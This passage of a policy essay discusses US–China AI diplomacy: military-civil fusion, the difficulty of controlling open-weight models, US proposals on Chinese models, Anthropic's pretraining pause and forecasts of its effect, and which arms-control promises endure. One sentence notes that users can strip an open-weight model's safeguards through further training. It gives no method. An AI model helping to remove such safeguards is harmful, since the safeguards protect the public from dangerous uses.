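The state's control over Chinese companies also makes their civilian work harder to trust. Under "military–civil fusion", which Xi made a national strategy in 2015, the armed forces draw on the technology of private companies and universities, which can use military research in return. A 2017 law also obliges Chinese organisations to assist the intelligence services. The House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models (2026) has an annex on the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force and Z.ai, which it calls by its former name, Zhipu. A limit that covered only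 military laboratories would therefore leave out much of what the Chinese armed forces could use. Beijing has the same difficulty with the United States, whose forces used Claude in the war with Iran.

The fusion policy also does not prove that the state controls everything. FireEye doubted that Beijing directed all 72 hacking groups to the same degree, because they seemed to include contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as soldiers. If a Chinese AI company broke an agreement, Washington might not be able to tell whether the company had disobeyed Beijing or followed its orders.

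### Models that nobody can recall

Once an open-weight model is released, its developer cannot see what people ask it, refuse dangerous requests or withdraw it. Users can also remove its safeguards with further training and ignore its licence. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right points, most obviously before release.

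A US–China rule on use would therefore do little about models that people have already downloaded. It would also soon become less effective if it covered only American companies. If Chinese open-weight models are four to nine months behind American models, an ability that American companies restrict with safeguards will be available without those safeguards in less than a year. China's decisions about what to publish may be the most valuable thing it can offer in a negotiation.

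American officials have been more concerned about dependence on these models. The House report compares them to equipment from Huawei, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well. It finds that Chinese models are already in wide use across the American economy and hard to track. The main proposals of 2026 were:

- **Trade restrictions.** The Commerce Department had considered in 2025 whether to put several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would block American access to their technology without a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that officials were weighing limits on government purchases and security warnings in July. No Chinese open-weight developer had gone on the list for copying American models by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.
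- **American alternatives.** A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).
- **Disclosure.** Companies would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. One example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that officials wanted to discourage such use without angering industry or Beijing.

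These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese models, but none would stop a criminal from downloading one. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with Beijing, has also discussed the disclosure plan. It could offer to exempt models that pass agreed safety tests before release. This would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to take the tests.

### Can one company slow down first?

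Many people who build frontier models want to be able to slow down if others do too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They warned that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement and later paused some training. Fortune (2026) observed that both were also trying not to fall far enough behind to lose customers.

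On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a further step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work.

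Amodei calls a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that research continued during the pause, and thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

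Lifland is more hopeful about waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. In the group's model, keeping this up throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as a legal requirement, would delay it by about two months.

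These forecasts are very uncertain, and the group favours a much longer slowdown. The delay might also achieve more than the estimated two or three days, because better security could prevent a theft that would save a rival months of work. But the estimate suggests that one company would gain little time for diplomacy by postponing a training run.

Amodei argues that good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. Anthropic tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in it. This may work for practices that place little burden on a company, such as admitting outside evaluators. It is less likely to work for long delays, since a competitor gains by ignoring them. Amodei also wants legislation and coordination with China, though he rejects a full pause. Lifland thinks a safe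 slowdown would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would have the United States pause first to show Beijing that it was serious.

### What has outlasted distrust

Promises between rivals have lasted longest when each side wanted to keep them anyway, or could quickly see a breach and respond. The ban on blinding lasers is an example of the first, and SALT II of the second. The 1972 naval agreement also had yearly meetings of officers, which did not depend on good relations between the leaders.

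A promise not to let AI launch nuclear weapons belongs with the first kind. A promise to test open-weight models before release could belong with the second, because other countries could repeat the tests on the published model. A promise to give up a useful military or commercial advantage, when the other government could not check, would be much more like the 2015 agreement and would probably last only as long as both governments had some other reason to keep it.

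The two sides could limit the harm from a broken promise by exchanging small concessions that are easy to withdraw. For example, Washington could renew its licences for rented computing power every six months, and only for Chinese companies that had put their new models through the agreed tests.
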